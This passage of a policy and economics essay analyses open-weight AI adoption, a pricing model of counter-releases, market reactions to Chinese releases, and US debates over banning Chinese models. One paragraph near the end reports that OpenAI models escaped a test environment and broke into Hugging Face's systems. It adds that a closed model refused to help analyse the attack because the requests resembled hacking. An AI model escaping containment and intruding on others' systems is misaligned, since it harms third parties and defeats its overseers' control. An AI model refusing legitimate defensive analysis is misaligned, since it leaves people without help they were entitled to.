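For downloads, the range of sizes matters more. Alibaba publishes models for nearly every kind of machine, while OpenAI has only two sizes. A developer can start with a Qwen model on a laptop and later move to a larger one on a server without learning a new family. theCUBE Research expects this to create a lasting standard, which a few very large models can't do. Moonshot and MiniMax publish almost nothing below 70 billion parameters and get few downloads, although their models are among the best. American developers also release few of the largest models. In five of the first seven months of 2026, no original American open model exceeded 130 billion parameters, according to Wallstreetcn's *过去7个月，美国开源模型向中国“抄作业”* (2026), and most American releases above 100 billion were modified Chinese models.

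Google does offer small models, so something else must separate Gemma from Qwen. It may be ease of fine-tuning, since researchers are already used to Qwen. In Lambert and Brand's *Open models recap* of July 2026, Lambert thought the Gemma models were "really matching" Qwen's in adoption but might be harder to use for research, and that changing this could take several generations. The habit of using Qwen also reinforces itself, because each published method that works on Qwen gives the next researcher a reason to start there. Luong's *Two Loops* (2026), a paper for a US congressional commission, describes a similar loop in which wide adoption leads to improvements and then to more adoption.

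OpenAI has little of this kind of following. In September 2026, only 8% of the downloads credited to it were of copies published by other accounts, compared with 38% for Qwen and 70% for Mistral. One reason is that OpenAI released gpt-oss already compressed, so fewer people need someone else's compressed version. OpenAI also withheld the base models that many fine-tuners prefer, and people seem mostly to run gpt-oss unmodified.

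Frequent releases have a limited direct effect on adoption. No model from 2026 is among the 25 most downloaded on Hugging Face, and 13 of the 25 date from 2022. The number of Qwen derivatives grew steadily through the year instead of jumping with each launch. Lambert (2026) observes in *Open models in perpetual catch-up* that many users set up an open model once and never replace it. New releases probably matter because they reach people who are starting new projects. After Meta stopped releasing Llama models, it kept most of its downloads for a year, but new users went elsewhere.

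Luong also points to low prices. Those can matter on a marketplace, where customers pay for each token, but gpt-oss and Qwen are both free to download.

The licence is probably a minor cause of the differences in adoption. Hugging Face lists Apache 2.0 among the reasons for Qwen's success, but gpt-oss has the same licence, and K3's licence restrictions did not stop Harvey from using it. Gemma's adoption rose after Google switched to Apache 2.0, but Gemma 4 was also a much better model than Gemma 3, so it is unclear how much the licence contributed.

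Users don't seem to avoid models because they are American. Qwen3.5-122B and Nemotron 3 Super are about the same size, but Nemotron had more than twice as many downloads after a week and 60% more after two months. Some of that lead must come from Nvidia's fame and its reach among people who own its chips. Lambert and Brand take the high scores of both American models as a sign that such models are relatively popular. If they are right, a wider choice of American models, particularly small ones, would lead developers to download more of them.

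### Lambert's forecast

In spring 2026, Lambert predicted in Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) that the United States would slowly regain ground in adoption from early 2027. He argued that the momentum had already shifted but China's growth would take a long time to slow and then reverse. He based this on Gemma 4, which he called "a wild success", Nemotron, and the American start-up Arcee AI. He also expected Chinese laboratories to have trouble raising money, perhaps before the end of 2026.

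His date has not arrived, and the signs since are mixed. More American companies now publish open models, among them Thinking Machines and Poolside, and Gemma's small models are doing well. Qwen gains a steady 180 to 210 new derivatives a day, so its total is growing more slowly in percentage terms.

But Qwen's share of downloads rose by 22 percentage points in the year to September, and seven of the ten most-used models on OpenRouter in August were Chinese. Alibaba, which had been keeping some of its newest models closed, announced in July that its next big model would be open. Chinese developers also showed little sign of running out of money. In late August, Nolan's newsletter reported that DeepSeek was seeking $7.4 billion at a valuation of $74 billion.

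## Whether a counter-release blunts a spoiler strategy

gpt-oss and Gemma found many users, yet Chinese models' share of downloads kept growing. A counter-release could still pay off if it made rivals' free models less harmful to the leader's business. The argument that it does so needs five premises:

1. A spoiler's free model harms a leader by limiting what the leader can charge.
2. The spoiler needs users and developers to keep the strategy going.
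3. A free model from the leader takes those users and developers away.
4. The spoiler then stops publishing, or its models matter less.
5. The leader gains more from this than it loses on its own paid models.

### Prices, users and the threat of switching

Free models do limit what leaders can charge, though customers were slow to switch. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (Taboga, 2026) cites a study of the marketplace OpenRouter from May to September 2025. Closed models processed about 80% of the tokens there, at an average of $1.86 per million, while open models cost $0.23 and performed about 90% as well. Taboga estimates that by late July 2026 the closed models of Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI had only 23% of the tokens. The start-up Lindy reportedly moved all of its traffic from Claude to DeepSeek to save several million dollars. Axios reported in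 *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) that companies were already moving to cheaper Chinese models before Kimi K3 appeared.

A spoiler may not need users. A free model holds prices down because customers could switch to it, even if they never do. A law firm can pay $2 instead of $10 for a contract review because a free alternative exists. Even if OpenAI won over every developer who now uses Qwen, the firm could still threaten to use Qwen, since the weights would still be online.

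Users matter more for the spoiler's next model. Lambert thinks Chinese laboratories first published their weights to get adoption, attention and feedback, especially from the San Francisco Bay Area. A company that serves its own model also collects conversations and corrections, which competitors can't easily buy. It learns much less from people who run the weights on their own machines, but it can study the derivatives they publish. Popularity also helps it raise money. Taking users away might slow a spoiler down later, but it does nothing about the models already published.

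Whether the leader gains from a counter-release depends on how much it lowers its price, how many users it wins and how likely the rival is to stop. We can compare these effects with a simple economic model.

### A market with one paid model

Suppose buyers differ only in how much they care about quality. Each buyer has a taste *t*, uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, and a model of quality *q* is worth *t* × *q* to that buyer. The leader sells a model of quality 10 at price *p*, the best free model has quality *s*, and running either costs nothing.

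A buyer pays for the leader's model if 10*t* − *p* is at least *st*, which means that *t* must be at least *p*/(10 − *s*). The leader's revenue, per buyer in the market, is the price times the share of buyers who pay:

$$R = p\left(1 - \frac{p}{10-s}\right)$$

Revenue is highest when

$$p = \frac{10-s}{2}, \qquad R = \frac{10-s}{4}$$

| Best free model | Leader's best price | Leader's revenue |
|---|---|---|
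| None | 5 | 2.5 |
| Quality 6 | 2 | 1.0 |
| Quality 7 | 1.5 | 0.75 |
| Quality 8 | 1 | 0.5 |

At the price that maximizes the leader's revenue, half of the buyers pay, whatever the free model's quality. The other half use the free model if there is one. A rival that publishes a model of quality 6 therefore doesn't take any paying customers, but it reduces the leader's revenue by 60% because the leader has to lower its price by that much.

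If the leader counters by publishing its own model of quality 6, its revenue stays the same, because buyers could already get that quality for free. If it publishes one of quality 7, it wins all the free users, but its revenue drops from 1.0 to 0.75 because its paying customers now have a better free alternative. That drop helps the rival if the rival only wanted to reduce the leader's revenue.

The leader's price depends on how good the best free model is, regardless of who published it, so no release of weights can raise that price. The leader can raise it by improving its paid model, and each extra point of quality brings in 0.25. Otherwise it has to stop free models from improving, or get a government to keep them away from customers.

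Running a model costs money even if the weights are free. Stratechery's *Who's Afraid of Chinese Models?* gives the example of a provider that spends 50 cents on computing for every dollar of revenue. If the paid and free models cost the same to run, say 1 per buyer, the leader raises its price by 1 and earns the same profit as before. The buyers who care least about quality then use neither model, so there are fewer free users to win.

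Taboga notes that the paid product also includes the software around the model, access to search and other tools, reliable servers, and a supplier the customer can hold to a contract. At launch K3 produced 33 tokens a second, about half as many as GPT-5.6 Sol. If such advantages make the leader's product worth 12 instead of 10, the leader earns 1.5 instead of 1.0 against a free model of quality 6. But the leader has these advantages whether or not it makes a counter-release.

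### Deterring the next model

A leader might accept a loss now if its free model discouraged the rival from making a better one. Altman relied on this effect in his 2022 email to OpenAI's board. In a second period of the example, the rival publishes a model of quality 8 unless it gives up, while the leader's paid model stays at 10.

If the leader does nothing, it earns 1.0 and then 0.5, for a total of 1.5. If it publishes a model of quality 7 in the first period, it earns 0.75. Suppose this makes the rival give up with probability *d*. The leader then earns another 0.75 if the rival gives up and 0.5 if it doesn't, so its expected total is

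$$0.75 + 0.75d + 0.5(1-d) = 1.25 + 0.25d$$

This reaches 1.5 only if *d* is 1, so the leader can at best break even on revenue, and only if the free model is certain to deter the rival.

The result depends on how good the rival's next model would have been. If it would have reached quality 9, deterrence saves the leader twice as much, and a 50% chance of success is enough to break even. A smaller release also needs a lower chance of success. Publishing a model of quality 6.5 costs 0.125 and saves 0.375 if it works, so the leader breaks even with a one-in-three chance. But a model that barely beats the rival's is unlikely to make the rival give up. Matching the rival's model costs nothing, so any deterrence would be a gain, though a company seems unlikely to abandon its next model because someone else equalled its last one.

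Judd's *Credible Spatial Preemption* (1985) showed that a company may not be able to keep competitors out by filling the market with its own products if it would later want to withdraw some of them. If a company sells both tea and coffee and a newcomer starts selling coffee, competition lowers the price of coffee. Some tea buyers then switch to coffee, so the company does better to stop selling coffee and let the price recover. A newcomer that foresees this is not deterred. Judd found that entry is more likely when the products are close substitutes and when leaving a market costs little.

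Publishing weights only partly answers Judd's objection. OpenAI can't withdraw gpt-oss, but it can stop publishing newer models, which has nearly the same effect once gpt-oss falls behind. A rival planning next year's model has to guess whether the leader will keep releasing open models, and OpenAI has apparently not released a general-purpose successor to gpt-oss. Google's threat to keep releasing them is more believable, at least for models that run on one chip, because it has released four generations of Gemma.

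*A note on credible spatial preemption in an entry–exit game* (Murooka, 2013) found that crowding out competitors can work in a different setting, where a company can open stores in enough locations around a circular city. The closest equivalent for AI would be a free model for every size of machine, and Alibaba comes closer to offering that than any American company.

### What a free user has to be worth

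The leader may value free users for reasons other than this year's revenue. These users might later buy a paid model, build tools that work best with the leader's products, or teach its methods to others. Let *v* be the value of one free user in one period. The leader's free model of quality 7 attracts half the buyers, so it brings in 0.5*v* and costs 0.25. It pays for itself if *v* is at least 0.5, a quarter of the 2 that a paying customer paid before the release.

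That is a lot for someone who pays nothing. If the only benefit were later sales at the new price of 1.5, one free user in three would have to buy. Deterrence reduces the requirement. With the second period included, and assuming that the free users leave if the rival reaches quality 8, the leader breaks even when

$$v = \frac{1-d}{2(1+d)}$$

At a 50% chance of deterrence, a free user needs to be worth only about 0.17.

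The leader could also attract more users by cutting the price of its paid model. The table compares its options in a single period against a free model of quality 6, assuming two equally good free models split their users evenly.

| Leader's choice | Revenue | Buyers who pay the leader | Buyers who use its free model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change nothing | 1.0 | 50% | 0% |
| Publish quality 6 | 1.0 | 50% | 25% |
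| Publish quality 7 | 0.75 | 50% | 50% |
| Cut the price to 1.5 | 0.94 | 62.5% | 0% |
| Cut the price to 1 | 0.75 | 75% | 0% |

Matching the rival is the best of these options unless free users are very valuable. Beating the rival brings in another 25% of buyers and costs 0.25, so it is worth doing only if *v* is more than 1, which is half the price of the paid model. This may be why Google's Gemma 4 roughly equalled Qwen models of its size, and why OpenAI released a model that was the best of those that run on a single chip but not the best overall.

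A small price cut costs the leader as much per additional user as releasing the weights of a quality-7 model, and a large cut costs more. But a price cut attracts paying customers and, unlike a weight release, can be reversed the next month.

### Fighting brands and lock-in

A fighting brand is a product that a company introduces at the cheap end of its range to fight a new competitor. Johnson and Myatt worked out when one makes sense in *Multiproduct Quality Competition* (2002 working paper, published in the *American Economic Review* in 2003). Their answer depends on marginal revenue, the extra revenue from selling one more unit. If marginal revenue falls steadily as sales grow, as it does when customers' tastes are uniformly distributed, a fighting brand is never the best response. The company should sell less at the cheap end, or leave it, to protect prices at the top.

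The answer can change if the market has two groups of buyers. Suppose 40 of every 100 buyers are businesses that value quality four times as much as the other 60, home users. A company can make a product of quality 1 or 2 at no cost. Without competition, its best option is to sell only the better product to the 40 businesses, at a price of 8. Then a competitor starts selling 50 units of the basic product. The price of the basic product falls to 1, and the better product now sells for 5. The company can sell 10 basic units to home users at 1 each without reducing any price further, so it gains by doing so.

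According to Johnson and Myatt, IBM responded to a cheaper Hewlett-Packard printer by introducing the LaserPrinter E, which was its existing printer with software that slowed it from ten pages a minute to five. After AMD entered the market for the generation of chips before the 486, Intel released the 486SX, a version of the 486 without the unit for fast arithmetic.

The AI market probably contains distinct groups, such as hobbyists and large companies, so a cheap model could be a sensible response to Qwen. But the fighting brand in this theory has a price and earns revenue, while gpt-oss earns OpenAI nothing directly. The cheapest models in OpenAI's paid range are a closer match to the LaserPrinter E. A fighting brand also does not undo the damage, since the better product in the example still sells for 5 instead of 8.

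A fighting brand may not drive the competitor away either. British Airways launched a low-cost airline, Go, after easyJet started flying, and the press suspected British Airways of trying to drive easyJet out. Johnson and Myatt note that if that was the aim, it failed, because easyJet kept growing. They think British Airways may simply have wanted a share of the market easyJet had opened.

*The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives a better reason to value free users. In it, a developer chooses a fee and a degree of openness, knowing that a competitor will arrive in the next period. A customer who builds an application on the developer's model gradually learns to get good results from it, which makes switching harder. Openness helps the customer adapt the model, but some of what the developer discloses also makes the competitor's model easier to adopt.

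The best choice depends on how much the customer learns:

- If it learns little, the developer opens its model fully, charges a high fee and accepts that the customer will leave.
- If it learns more, the developer keeps the fee high but restricts openness so that leaving is harder.
- If it learns a great deal, the developer charges a low fee and opens the model more, though not completely, because the customer's experience will keep it from leaving.

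The last case is the best argument for a counter-release. A developer who has spent a year fine-tuning Gemma knows its quirks, and may choose the next Gemma even if Qwen is slightly better. But Xu and colleagues also find that keeping customers is harder if their experience carries over to other models, and in this market much of it does. For example, a company can use the legal documents it prepared for training gpt-oss to train Qwen. Most of the developers who have stayed loyal longest are Qwen users.

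In *A Formal Model of the Economic Impacts of AI Openness Regulation*, Qiu, Laufer and colleagues (2025) offer an explanation for Google's releases that involves no rival. Their model has one developer of a general model and one company that adapts it. The developer tends to keep a strong model closed because it can sell it as it is. It opens a weak model, partly or fully, because the other company's improvements make the model more valuable and because the developer gains some reputation from openness. A counter-release strategy would also produce strong closed models and weaker open ones, so that pattern alone is poor evidence of a defensive purpose.

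On this reasoning, a leading company can win users and influence by releasing a free model, and these may even be worth the cost, but the release can't bring back its old prices.

### How investors reacted to R1 and K3

Stock prices can roughly show which companies a free model hurts. Taboga compared how far prices moved over a few days around the releases of DeepSeek R1 and Kimi K3. Investors reacted to R1 mainly between 24 and 27 January 2025, several days after its release, once early users and analysts had reported on it.

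| | R1, 24–27 January 2025 | K3, 15–17 July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| S&P 500 index | −1.5% | −1.5% |
| Nvidia | −17.0% | −4.6% |
| Alphabet (Google) | −4.2% | −6.5% |
| OpenAI, futures | no data | −5.0% |
| Anthropic, futures | no data | −1.8% |
| MiniMax | no data | −17.1% |
| Zhipu AI | no data | −35.1% |

After R1, investors seem to have worried mostly about chips. DeepSeek said it had trained the model cheaply, which suggested that AI companies would need fewer chips. K3 came with no such claim and sold at prices not far below the leaders'. It did the most harm to two other Chinese laboratories that publish open-weight models. Before K3, Zhipu's GLM-5.2 had the highest score of any open model on Artificial Analysis's index.

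These figures can't isolate the effect of either release. Companies were reporting earnings in both periods, and in July 2026 investors were also revaluing chip makers and reacting to renewed fighting between the United States and Iran. The OpenAI and Anthropic figures come from thinly traded futures on cryptocurrency exchanges, since neither company was listed. Still, the difference between a 35% fall and a 5% fall is large enough to take seriously.

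Some evidence suggests that a counter-release could hurt a spoiler. The release of K3, a better open model, may have cost Zhipu a third of its market value in two days, and an open model from Google might have done the same. But Google's model would also have had to be better, and the worked example shows what releasing such a model costs a company with a paid one to protect. gpt-oss scored below both R1 and Qwen3 at launch, so its release did little to test the idea. Alibaba, Tencent and Xiaomi publish free models but earn most of their money elsewhere, and their shares barely fell or even rose after K3, so a leading company would have trouble hurting them this way.

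Björkegren instead studied bond yields around 47 model releases from late 2022 to 2025, including several Gemma models and gpt-oss. Yields on long-term US government bonds fell by about 0.1 percentage points around the median closed release and rose by about the same amount around the median open one. They moved in the same direction for Chinese and non-Chinese open models, which fits the idea that it matters little who publishes a free model. But bond yields reflect expectations about the whole economy, and he acknowledges that the release dates may coincide with other news. He also saw signs that shares in American technology companies did worse around open releases, but the data were too noisy to be sure.

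Lower prices need not reduce revenue if they attract enough new customers. The worked example is too pessimistic on this point because it assumes a fixed number of buyers. Between January 2025 and July 2026, weekly use on OpenRouter grew from 0.53 trillion tokens to 58 trillion. Closed models from the four leading American laboratories lost most of their share, but use of those models still grew almost fortyfold. Taboga concludes that free models move profits around the industry without eliminating them. He compares them to open-source software, which spread in the 1990s. Microsoft was openly hostile to the free Linux operating system at first, but later supported it on its own cloud service. He adds that such changes did not help companies whose main product became free.

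### Rivals kept publishing

Chinese laboratories kept publishing models after gpt-oss. In *On Kimi K3*, Zvi Mowshowitz lists the ten releases between R1 and K3 that came closest to causing another panic about Chinese AI. Six of them are Chinese models released after gpt-oss: DeepSeek V3.1, V3.2 and V4, Kimi K2 Thinking and K2.5, and GLM-5.2. K3 followed in July 2026.

Free American models did not keep the Chinese companies from raising money either. Altman had hoped in 2022 that a free OpenAI model would do this to newcomers. In the days after K3's launch, Moonshot was reportedly preparing to list in Hong Kong at a valuation of about $30 billion, although its annualized revenue in June was only $300 million.

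Alibaba moved from closed to open when it promised to publish the weights of Qwen 3.8, its next large model. Mowshowitz thinks it gave up on selling closed models because they weren't good enough to compete. If so, competition from the leaders' stronger paid models pushed Alibaba towards open weights, and the free models from OpenAI and Google don't seem to have countered that pressure.

Chinese companies might have published even more, or better, models without gpt-oss and Gemma, but any deterrent effect was too small to notice while their gap with the American leaders was shrinking. Lambert estimated that K3 had reduced the gap from 6–9 months to 3–5. Mowshowitz, who is more sceptical of K3, guessed six months.

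### Cutting prices instead

On 30 July 2026, three days after Moonshot published K3's weights, OpenAI cut the prices of two of its closed models. According to OpenAI's *Advancing the price-performance frontier with GPT‑5.6* (2026), the price of GPT-5.6 Luna, the cheapest model in the family, fell 80% to $0.20 per million input tokens and $1.20 per million output tokens. The price of the mid-range Terra fell 20%, and the price of Sol, the strongest, stayed the same.

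OpenAI attributed the cuts to greater efficiency. It said Sol had helped rewrite the software that runs the models, which reduced serving costs by 20%, and that Sol's experiments had made token generation over 15% more efficient. Those two gains are far too small to explain an 80% cut. OpenAI must have had other savings, been earning a large margin on Luna, or decided to accept a smaller one. Axios' *OpenAI cuts GPT-5.6 prices* (2026) noted that such cuts often come months after a launch, whereas this one came after three weeks, and that cheap Chinese models had increased pressure on OpenAI and Anthropic to justify their prices.

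The pattern fits the worked example. Free models are closest to Luna and furthest from Sol, so Luna's price had the furthest to fall. Before the cut, Luna's output cost about $6 per million tokens, compared with $4.40 for GLM-5.2. Afterwards it cost about a quarter as much as GLM-5.2's. OpenAI also said Luna matched the best models of a year earlier at about 6% of their cost per task, so the company was now selling, at a low price, capability that a free model might otherwise have offered.

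Within days of K3's launch, Anthropic responded with a stronger paid model, Claude Opus 5, which took first place on Artificial Analysis's index. Ars Technica's *OpenAI and Anthropic in price war as Chinese AI rivals gain ground* (2026) reported that Anthropic was advertising it as half the price of Fable 5. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI released a large free model in response to K3.

Cutting Luna's price doesn't help a hospital that must keep its records on site, or a researcher who wants to change a model's weights. OpenAI can compete with Qwen for these users only by releasing an open-weight model. For other users, a cheap API does most of what a counter-release would do, and OpenAI keeps the revenue.

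### "AI communism"

A leading AI company that can't counter free models by releasing its own has good reason to complain about them. Dean Ball of OpenAI did so in July 2026, in the post where he warned of "full AI communism", though he presented it as his own analysis and had held similar views before joining the company. He called open-weight models "inherently decelerationist" on the grounds that they deter investment, and used "communism" to mean the state providing AI as a public good. As evidence, he said that when he worked in the White House, supporters of open models had lobbied him for a federal data centre costing tens or hundreds of billions of dollars, where start-ups would train models at a subsidy and give them away.

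The point about investment has a sound basis. Suppose training a model of quality 10 costs 2 in the worked example. Without a free alternative, the leader earns 2.5 and makes a profit. With a free model of quality 6 available, it earns 1.0, so it would not train the model. Lambert, who supports open models, agrees with Ball here. He expects free models to reduce the profits the leaders can reinvest and the amount investors will give them, but not enough to stop OpenAI and Anthropic from being among the world's most valuable companies. He sees the resulting slowdown as a benefit.

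Stout (2026), in *Open Models, Closed Minds*, disputes the rest. He argues that private companies supply plenty of public goods, and that open-source software is the standard example. Linux copied many functions of Windows, yet it became the basis for Android and much of cloud computing. He also sees a contradiction in Ball's position. If the best models remain much more valuable than free ones, customers will pay for them, and if customers won't pay, the models weren't worth the price.

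Stout is right about communism but too quick to see a contradiction, because a paid model can be much better than the free one and still earn too little to cover its training costs, as in the example. The example may not describe the real market. Nvidia's quarterly revenue rose from $44 billion in the spring of 2025 to $82 billion a year later, so R1 and gpt-oss clearly hadn't stopped companies from buying chips. But the American leaders' closed models still had 62% of OpenRouter's tokens in January 2026. Their share collapsed only in the following six months, and any effect on investment would take longer to appear.

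In June, in a passage that Willison quoted, Ball wrote that laboratories earn their margins in the few months after a release, before competitors catch up. A year-old free model hardly affects those margins, so gpt-oss costs OpenAI little. For the same reason, it can't do much to a rival that is only a few months behind.

Stout also argues that companies selling below cost to ruin their competitors normally need to raise prices afterwards to recover their losses, and he can't see how a laboratory that gives its weights away could do that. He is responding to the claim that Chinese companies are dumping their models on the American market, but a leading company that publishes a model to drive them out would face the same problem. Even if it succeeded, everyone would still have its free model, so it could charge no more for ordinary work than before.

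### Slower effects, and rivals who don't need a profit

The effects of losing users could take years to show. A laboratory with fewer users gets less feedback, earns less from its own API and has a harder time raising money, so its later models may be worse. In the worked example, suppose publishing a model of quality 7 doesn't stop the rival but holds it to 7.5 in the second period instead of 8. The leader loses 0.25 in the first period and gains 0.125 in the second. If the rival stays half a point behind where it would have been, the leader breaks even after two such periods and profits from then on.

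A counter-release would most plausibly work by drawing users away from the rival, but the leader would have to take a large share of them, which neither OpenAI nor Google has done. The rival would also have to depend on those users. Most Chinese laboratories have a large market at home, and after K3 Moonshot had more customers than its chips could serve, so losing some of them to gpt-oss would hardly have hurt it.

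Profit may have little influence on some rivals. Taboga notes that Chinese laboratories benefit from state investment funds, public computing centres and vouchers that reduce the cost of computing and data. Krywko reported that President Xi Jinping called for "open source, collaboration and sharing" in AI at a conference in Shanghai in July 2026. Lambert believes that China's economic planners want wide adoption first and profits later, as with cars and solar panels. A government with that aim might respond to a popular American model by spending more.

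But state support is easy to exaggerate. Lambert thinks the laboratories began publishing weights for practical reasons, well before Xi endorsed it, and Taboga warns against treating low prices as proof of subsidies, since good engineering can also lower prices. Moonshot has to persuade private investors, and so does DeepSeek now that it is raising money. A good enough free model from a leading company could still make those investors harder to persuade.

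Mowshowitz, who says he has no inside information, expects Beijing to keep backing open models for as long as it can, then stop abruptly if it decides they have become dangerous. Ending that support would hold back new free models more than anything OpenAI or Google has published.

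## What the US government does for American open models

The US government, like China's, wants the world to use its country's free models. The Trump administration has publicly encouraged American open-weight models since July 2025 and has excused them from a testing scheme, but it has spent little on them. In the summer of 2026, its officials debated whether to shut out Chinese open-weight models, and the administration backed away from a ban.

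### The Action Plan

On 23 July 2025 the White House published America's AI Action Plan, a set of recommended policies with a short passage on open models (reproduced in AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan*, 2025). Officials argued for such models on practical grounds. Start-ups can build on them without depending on one supplier, businesses and agencies can use them on data they can't send elsewhere, and academics need the weights for rigorous experiments. Officials also wrote that open models might become global standards in some areas of business and research, and that America needs "leading open models founded on American values". OpenAI made nearly the same argument thirteen days later in the essay it published with gpt-oss.

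Officials left the decision to publish with the developer and promised only a "supportive environment". They recommended five steps:

- help create a financial market for computing power, so that start-ups and academics can buy it without long contracts
- persuade technology companies to contribute more computing, models and data to the National AI Research Resource, a pilot programme for researchers
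- turn that pilot into a lasting operation
- write a new national plan for AI research
- bring companies and officials together to help small and medium-sized businesses adopt open models

Only the step for smaller businesses mentions open models. A market for computing power would help a start-up that needs 500 chips for six weeks and can't afford a three-year contract. It would do little for OpenAI or Google, which already have the chips and hesitate to release open models because a free model may take sales from their paid ones. Interconnects' *The White House's plan for open models* argued that the country also needs to invest in organisations that can release strong open models without that conflict of interest.

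Trump did not follow the passage with an executive order on open models. The government's list, *President Trump's AI Strategy and Action Plan*, has eleven executive orders from his second term up to June 2026, on subjects such as exports, data-centre permits and "woke AI". None has open models in its title.

### Money and purchases

The clearest example of federal spending on open models is a grant to the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit laboratory in Seattle that publishes its training data and code along with its weights. In August 2025 the National Science Foundation announced $75 million for the institute to build open models for scientists, and Nvidia added $77 million. The institute sells no closed model, so the grant supports American open models but not defensive releases.

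Grants would be an odd way to persuade a leading AI company to make a defensive open-weight release, because the main cost to the company is lost sales, not training. The government would have to pay the company roughly as much as it lost in sales, and nobody seems to have proposed that.

In November 2025, Trump also launched the Genesis Mission, which opens federal supercomputers and data to AI research. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2025) presents it as a way to speed up scientific discovery. The mission may produce open models, but that isn't its purpose.

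Federal agencies could encourage open models by buying services built on them. But the Action Plan's only purchasing advice is to choose developers whose language models are objective and free from ideological bias, a standard that both open and closed models can meet.

AI companies offered closed models to federal agencies at almost no cost. The General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates purchases for the federal government, announced on 6 August 2025 that OpenAI would supply ChatGPT to agencies for a year at $1 each. OpenAI had released gpt-oss the day before. Anthropic and Google soon made similar offers. In September the GSA cleared Meta's Llama for federal use, with no price to negotiate because the weights were free. An agency that can get ChatGPT for a dollar saves almost nothing by downloading gpt-oss instead, and would need to find hardware to run it.

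### The debate over banning Chinese models

Some officials tried to restrict Chinese open models in 2025, according to unnamed sources in Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI*. The Commerce Department considered putting several Chinese laboratories on its Entity List, which would have cut off American access to them without a licence. It also drafted rules under its powers to protect supply chains. Security agencies considered a public warning about Chinese laboratories, and the White House considered an order that would have made American companies liable for security breaches if they hosted Chinese models. Officials who feared stifling innovation stopped all these plans, but some of those officials had left the government by the time Kimi K3 appeared on 16 July 2026.

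K3 revived the idea. The Decoder's *Silicon Valley’s rift over open source pushes back contemplated White House bans*, summarising New York Times reporting, says those in the debate included Trump's chief of staff, Susie Wiles, and the heads of the Treasury and Commerce departments, Scott Bessent and Howard Lutnick. Their options included sanctions, a trade blacklist and a ban on American cloud companies doing business with the Chinese developers. Just Security's *Regulate, Don’t Ban, Chinese AI Models* also lists emergency economic powers, a ban on Chinese models in government systems, and warning letters from regulators.

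For the largest models, a cloud ban could have worked almost as well as an outright ban. Few companies can run K3 on their own machines, so most depend on a host. A cloud ban would have had much less effect on small Qwen models, which run on a laptop.

In public, officials objected to how Moonshot had supposedly made K3. Michael Kratsios, Trump's chief technology adviser, accused the company of covertly distilling Anthropic's Fable, according to Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China*. He said ordinary distillation was vital to open innovation, but called covert distillation on a large scale theft. Bessent said sanctions and Entity List designations would be "on the table" for companies that did this. The administration could therefore punish Moonshot and still praise open weights.

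The accusation is weak. Moonshot denies it, and Just Security quotes Lambert's observation that Fable 5 came out too late to have influenced K3 much. The dispute also matters to American open models, because a broad rule against distillation would apply to American developers who use it to make small models.

### Reported lobbying by the closed laboratories

The New York Times reported that OpenAI and Anthropic pushed for restrictions on their Chinese rivals, citing national security. One source told Axios that every three to five months, leading laboratories or their allies had brought the administration an idea for banning open models. David Sacks, an outside adviser to the White House on AI, wrote on X that the leading closed laboratories "want the government to eliminate their open-source competition".

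These accounts come largely from unnamed people, some of whom had taken a side, and the Times is suing OpenAI over copyright. Brockman told Axios that he had not discussed a ban on Chinese open models with anyone in the administration, but his denial did not cover his colleagues. OpenAI told the Times that open and closed models both have a role, and that China's progress was a reason for a national framework. Anthropic declined to comment. Still, two news organisations reported the lobbying, and it would have served the companies' interests.

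In the worked example from the previous section, the leader earns 0.5 per buyer when the best free model has quality 8. If a ban removes that model and the best American free model has quality 6, the leader's revenue doubles to 1.0 per buyer. But if the government also helped American developers publish a model of quality 8, the leader would again earn 0.5. A closed laboratory therefore benefits from pressure on Chinese models only as long as American free models stay weaker than Chinese ones.

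A ban could also make counter-releases rarer. If American customers could no longer use Qwen or Kimi, OpenAI would have less reason to offer them a free model of its own. It would still compete with Chinese models abroad, where an American ban has little force and where OpenAI said it wanted developers to build on American models.

### The letter of 24 July

On 24 July, 25 companies and organisations opposed to a ban, including Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta, Palantir and Hugging Face, published an open letter, Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). They argued that open weights spread AI to more businesses, increase competition and free customers from dependence on one provider. They admitted that developers lose control of weights once they release them, but thought defenders against cyberattacks need models as capable as the attackers'. They asked policymakers for more computing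 power for start-ups and researchers, investment in shared datasets and tools, and no premature restrictions on open models.

Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* reported that Google and OpenAI signed over the following weekend and Anthropic did not. By 3 August more than 270 organisations had signed, according to Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026).

OpenAI's signature is hard, but not impossible, to reconcile with its reported lobbying. The letter never mentions China, so a company could sign it and still support sanctions against Moonshot. The signatories accepted that "unlawful efforts to extract value from closed models" are a legitimate concern, and asked for targeted laws against them instead of sweeping restrictions on distillation. None of them promised to publish a model, so signing was a much smaller commitment for OpenAI than releasing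 a successor to gpt-oss would have been.

Google's executives seem to have opposed a ban more firmly. According to the Times, they and executives at Nvidia, Microsoft and Meta worried that OpenAI and Anthropic would use a ban to lock in their market position. Google also sells closed models, but its cloud business gains from open ones.

On 27 July Nvidia launched an alliance for open security tools, which soon had more than 230 members. Its supporters could cite an incident from earlier that month, when OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems. Hugging Face tried to analyse the attack with a closed American model, which refused because the requests looked like hacking. It then used GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model that it could run itself. The incident is a good argument for open weights, but not particularly for American ones.

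After the outcry, the administration temporarily dropped the idea of a ban and turned to making American models more competitive. The letter was probably not the only reason. Industry officials told the Times they expected no harsh measures before Chinese leader Xi Jinping visited Washington in September.

### Testing for closed models only

On 2 June, Trump issued an executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, that set up a way to test powerful models before their release. The director of the National Security Agency uses classified tests of hacking ability to decide whether a model counts as a "covered frontier model". Developers can then give the government access for up to 30 days before they release such a model to other trusted partners. The scheme is voluntary, and the order rules out mandatory licensing. The order does not mention open weights,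 so it could have applied to any sufficiently capable model.

The process was less voluntary than it seemed. In June the Commerce Department imposed export controls on Anthropic. Two weeks later, OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners at the government's request, according to the Center for American Progress, a think tank. Altman called this "bad news". A company that could avoid the process would therefore avoid possible limits on its releases as well as paperwork.

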